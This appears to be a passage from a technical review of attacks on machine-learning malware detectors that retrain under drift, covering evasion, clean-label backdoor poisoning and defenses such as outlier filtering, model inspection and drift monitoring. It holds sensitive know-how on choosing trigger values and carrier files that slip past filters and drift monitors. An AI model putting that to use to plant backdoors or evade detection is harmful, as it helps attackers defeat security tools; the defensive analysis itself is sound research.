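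The training data were Windows files from BODMAS up to September 2019 and Android apps from 2019. For a later month, an analyst inspected the 500 most drifted files on each platform (8% of 6,212 Windows files and 12% of 4,103 Android apps) and blocked any malware among them. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier labelled the malware benign and the malware's drift score kept it out of the 500.

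The attacker knew 10% of the malware and 10% of the goodware in the original training set, and used these samples to train substitute models, each either a classifier or an autoencoder like CADE's. The attacker then used the substitute to compute one alteration to apply to all malware. The alteration could only increase feature values, and on Windows it could change only 17 of the 2,381 features, because changing the others might break the program. On Android, the attacker could add any of 16,978 features but added at most 500.

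In the evasion test, the attacker altered only malware. In the poisoning test, the attacker used the same alteration as the trigger and also planted benign files that contained it.

Evasion succeeded against the classifier alone 78% to 100% of the time on Windows and 71% to 99% on Android, depending mainly on the size of the alteration. Yang, Lie and Papernot present the success rates for evading both the classifier and the drift detector as curves, which differ from detector to detector.

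| What the attack must get past | Larger alterations | More planted files |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | Success generally rises | Success stays high: 87–100% on Windows, over 99% on Android |
| Classifier and CADE | Success can fall once alterations are large | Success can fall |
| Classifier and Transcendent, built on an autoencoder | Large alterations work better if the substitute was a classifier | Success can fall |
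| Classifier and Transcendent, built on the classifier's internal representation | Success on Windows is much higher than with the autoencoder | Not reported |

CADE can catch malware that evades the classifier, mainly because the two measure different things. A large alteration can push malware far onto the benign side of the classifier's boundary, but it also creates feature values unlike those of real goodware. CADE's autoencoder then places the file far from the benign centre, so CADE sends it to the analyst. CADE is especially likely to catch an alteration computed on a substitute classifier, because nothing in the alteration's objective keeps the file near that centre.

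Transcendent was easier to fool with large alterations because it measured distance from a decision boundary, so it accepted malware that lay far onto the benign side. When Transcendent used the classifier's internal representation, a change that moved a file towards goodware for either the classifier or Transcendent tended to do so for both.

Yang, Lie and Papernot attribute the fall in poisoning success to crowding. The autoencoder has to reconstruct each file, so it must keep planted files distinguishable from one another. As the number of planted files grows, the space near the benign centre fills up and the autoencoder places files with the trigger further away.

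Their measurements only partly support the crowding explanation, which fits the Android results better than the Windows ones. One Windows autoencoder compressed each file to eight numbers. When the attacker's substitute had the same design, the average distance of trigger-carrying files from the benign centre rose from 1.15 with 100 planted files to 2.33 with 1,000. When the substitute was a classifier, the distance fell from 1.77 to 1.67. In a larger autoencoder, which used 128 numbers, it fell for all three substitutes. On Android, the distance rose in five of six comparisons between 500 and 4,000 planted apps.

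Poisoning also added little to evasion on Windows. The largest alteration computed on a substitute classifier already got all malware past an unpoisoned classifier, so planting files couldn't improve on that. With the smallest alteration, planting 1,000 files raised success against the classifier from 77.7% to 85.5% when the alteration was computed on that substitute, but lowered it from 78.5% to 73.7% when it was computed on the small autoencoder. Poisoning helped more on Android, where it raised success from 72% to 88% when the attacker could add 50 features.

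Even these results come from an update that strongly favoured the attacker, because every file added to the original training set was planted. In a real update, genuine new files would dilute the planted ones and might change how the autoencoder arranges them. In another respect, the attacker was weaker than a real one might be, because Yang, Lie and Papernot computed each alteration against one substitute model, never against a classifier and an autoencoder together. Their results show that an attack on one model may fail against the pair, but an attack designed for both might still succeed.

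### Evasion that tries to leave no drift signal

A maintainer may also monitor the classifier's outputs across a whole population of samples. In *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, Acharya and Zhang (2026) tested whether malware could evade a classifier without noticeably changing those outputs. Their attacker had full access to a neural network trained on BODMAS. The attacker altered feature vectors and did not have to produce working programs.

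One measure of drift was the population stability index (PSI), which compared the malware probabilities that the network gave to original and altered malware. PSI is 0 when two distributions match and grows as they separate. With very small alterations, the drift signals stayed low, but the network labelled only about 3% of the malware as benign. Some of that malware may have evaded detection even without alteration, since the network's accuracy on unaltered files was reported only as over 95%.

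Larger changes raised success to 72% but also raised the average PSI from 0.10 to 0.51. Penalising differences between the altered and original malware gave the attacker a better trade-off between success and PSI in some settings. One version reached 95% success with a PSI of 0.33, which is still much higher than the smallest changes produced.

Some of this trade-off is unavoidable, because the monitor measures the same probabilities that the attack has to change. The test also altered all of the malware, but if one author's files make up only 2% of a month's malware, all of them could evade the classifier while barely changing the overall distribution. Goodware would dilute the signal further, since a maintainer without labels can't monitor malware separately. A population monitor is therefore better at detecting a broad campaign than a few carefully altered files.

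### Defending the update process

Severi and colleagues; Yang, Chen and colleagues; and Yang, Lie and Papernot do not test limits on how many training files each source may contribute, so the case for such limits relies on arithmetic. With a limit of 20 files per source per update, an attacker would need 300 sources to plant Severi and colleagues' 6,000 files, but only five to plant the 100 apps in *Jigsaw Puzzle*. A limit would make bulk poisoning harder but do little against a small attack spread over several accounts. It would also exclude useful goodware from honest sources that submit many files.

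#### Holding back suspicious files

Filtering has been tested more thoroughly, and its success depends on how closely the planted files resemble genuine benign ones. Severi and colleagues' best filter was an isolation forest, the outlier method that MADAR also uses. When the trigger had unusual values, the filter removed all 6,000 planted files, along with about 11,000 genuine benign files, less than 4% of the total benign set. In one test, filtering raised the detection rate for malware with the trigger from 56% to 99%.

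When the attacker instead chose values that occurred together in real goodware, the filter removed only 204 planted files, and detection stayed at about 83%. The filter also had to focus on the 32 most important features, because it found only about 1% of planted files when it used every feature.

In those tests, blending in reduced the share of malware that evaded detection from 44% to 17%. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, found that an attacker may be able to blend in with a smaller loss of effectiveness. They poisoned 1% of the training data and varied both the trigger's values and the benign files that carried it. These are their results on EMBER's 2018 data, where success means that the poisoned model misses malware the clean model caught.

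| Trigger values | Benign files used | Attack success without filtering | Planted files the filter removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Random | 78% | 100% |
| Common together in goodware | Random | 47% | 0.1% |
| Rare | Similar to malware | 98% | 100% |
| Common together in goodware | Similar to malware | 87% | 0% |

Choosing benign files that resembled malware made the attack much stronger without making it easier to filter. The attack was probably stronger because these files' other features do little to mark them as benign, so the model relies more on the trigger.

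With random benign files, the attacks succeeded much less often on the 64-bit Windows programs in EMBER2024, 16% of the time with rare values and 7% with blended ones. Utomo and colleagues changed only feature vectors and did not check that real programs could contain their triggers, so the high success rates may not hold for working malware. The filter's failure is still a reason not to rely on outlier removal alone.

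#### Testing the new model

A maintainer can test each new model on files from a trusted internal source before deploying it. This should catch poisoning that lowers overall accuracy, but it is a poor test for a backdoor because trusted files don't contain the trigger. Severi and colleagues' attacks changed the decision-tree model's accuracy on clean files by less than 0.1% on average. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, the poisoned models had F1 scores between 0.923 and 0.928, compared with 0.926 for the clean model.

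Inspecting the model itself can work better. Yang, Chen and colleagues tried an existing method, MNTD, which trains thousands of models with and without random backdoors, then trains another model to tell the two groups apart. MNTD had a ROC AUC of 0.92 against the blended version of Severi and colleagues' attack, with 4% of the data planted. It scored between 0.51 and 0.56 against Yang, Chen and colleagues' own family-specific backdoors, which is hardly better than guessing.

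Another option is to try to remove a possible backdoor by fine-tuning the trained model, as *PBP* (2024) does. The paper notes that such fine-tuning has had too little testing in the most realistic case, where only a small share of the training data is poisoned.

Keeping the previous model running for a while could also help. If it predates the planted files, it should still detect malware that the new model misses because of the trigger. An analyst could examine files on which the two models disagree. Ordinary drift will cause disagreements too, so the maintainer would need to measure how many files this adds to the analyst's workload.

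#### Using differently built detectors

Yang, Lie and Papernot's results suggest using a drift detector that does not share the classifier's internal representation, because one alteration is then less likely to fool both. On ordinary drift, however, choosing files by the classifier's own uncertainty worked better than using CADE's separate autoencoder.

A maintainer could divide the analysts' time between the two methods. With 50 labels a month, for example, analysts could label the 40 files the classifier is least certain about and the 10 that a separate detector scores as most unusual. The split would have to be tested against both ordinary drift and an attacker who knows about the split, since each label used to guard against attacks leaves one fewer for correcting the classifier's everyday errors.
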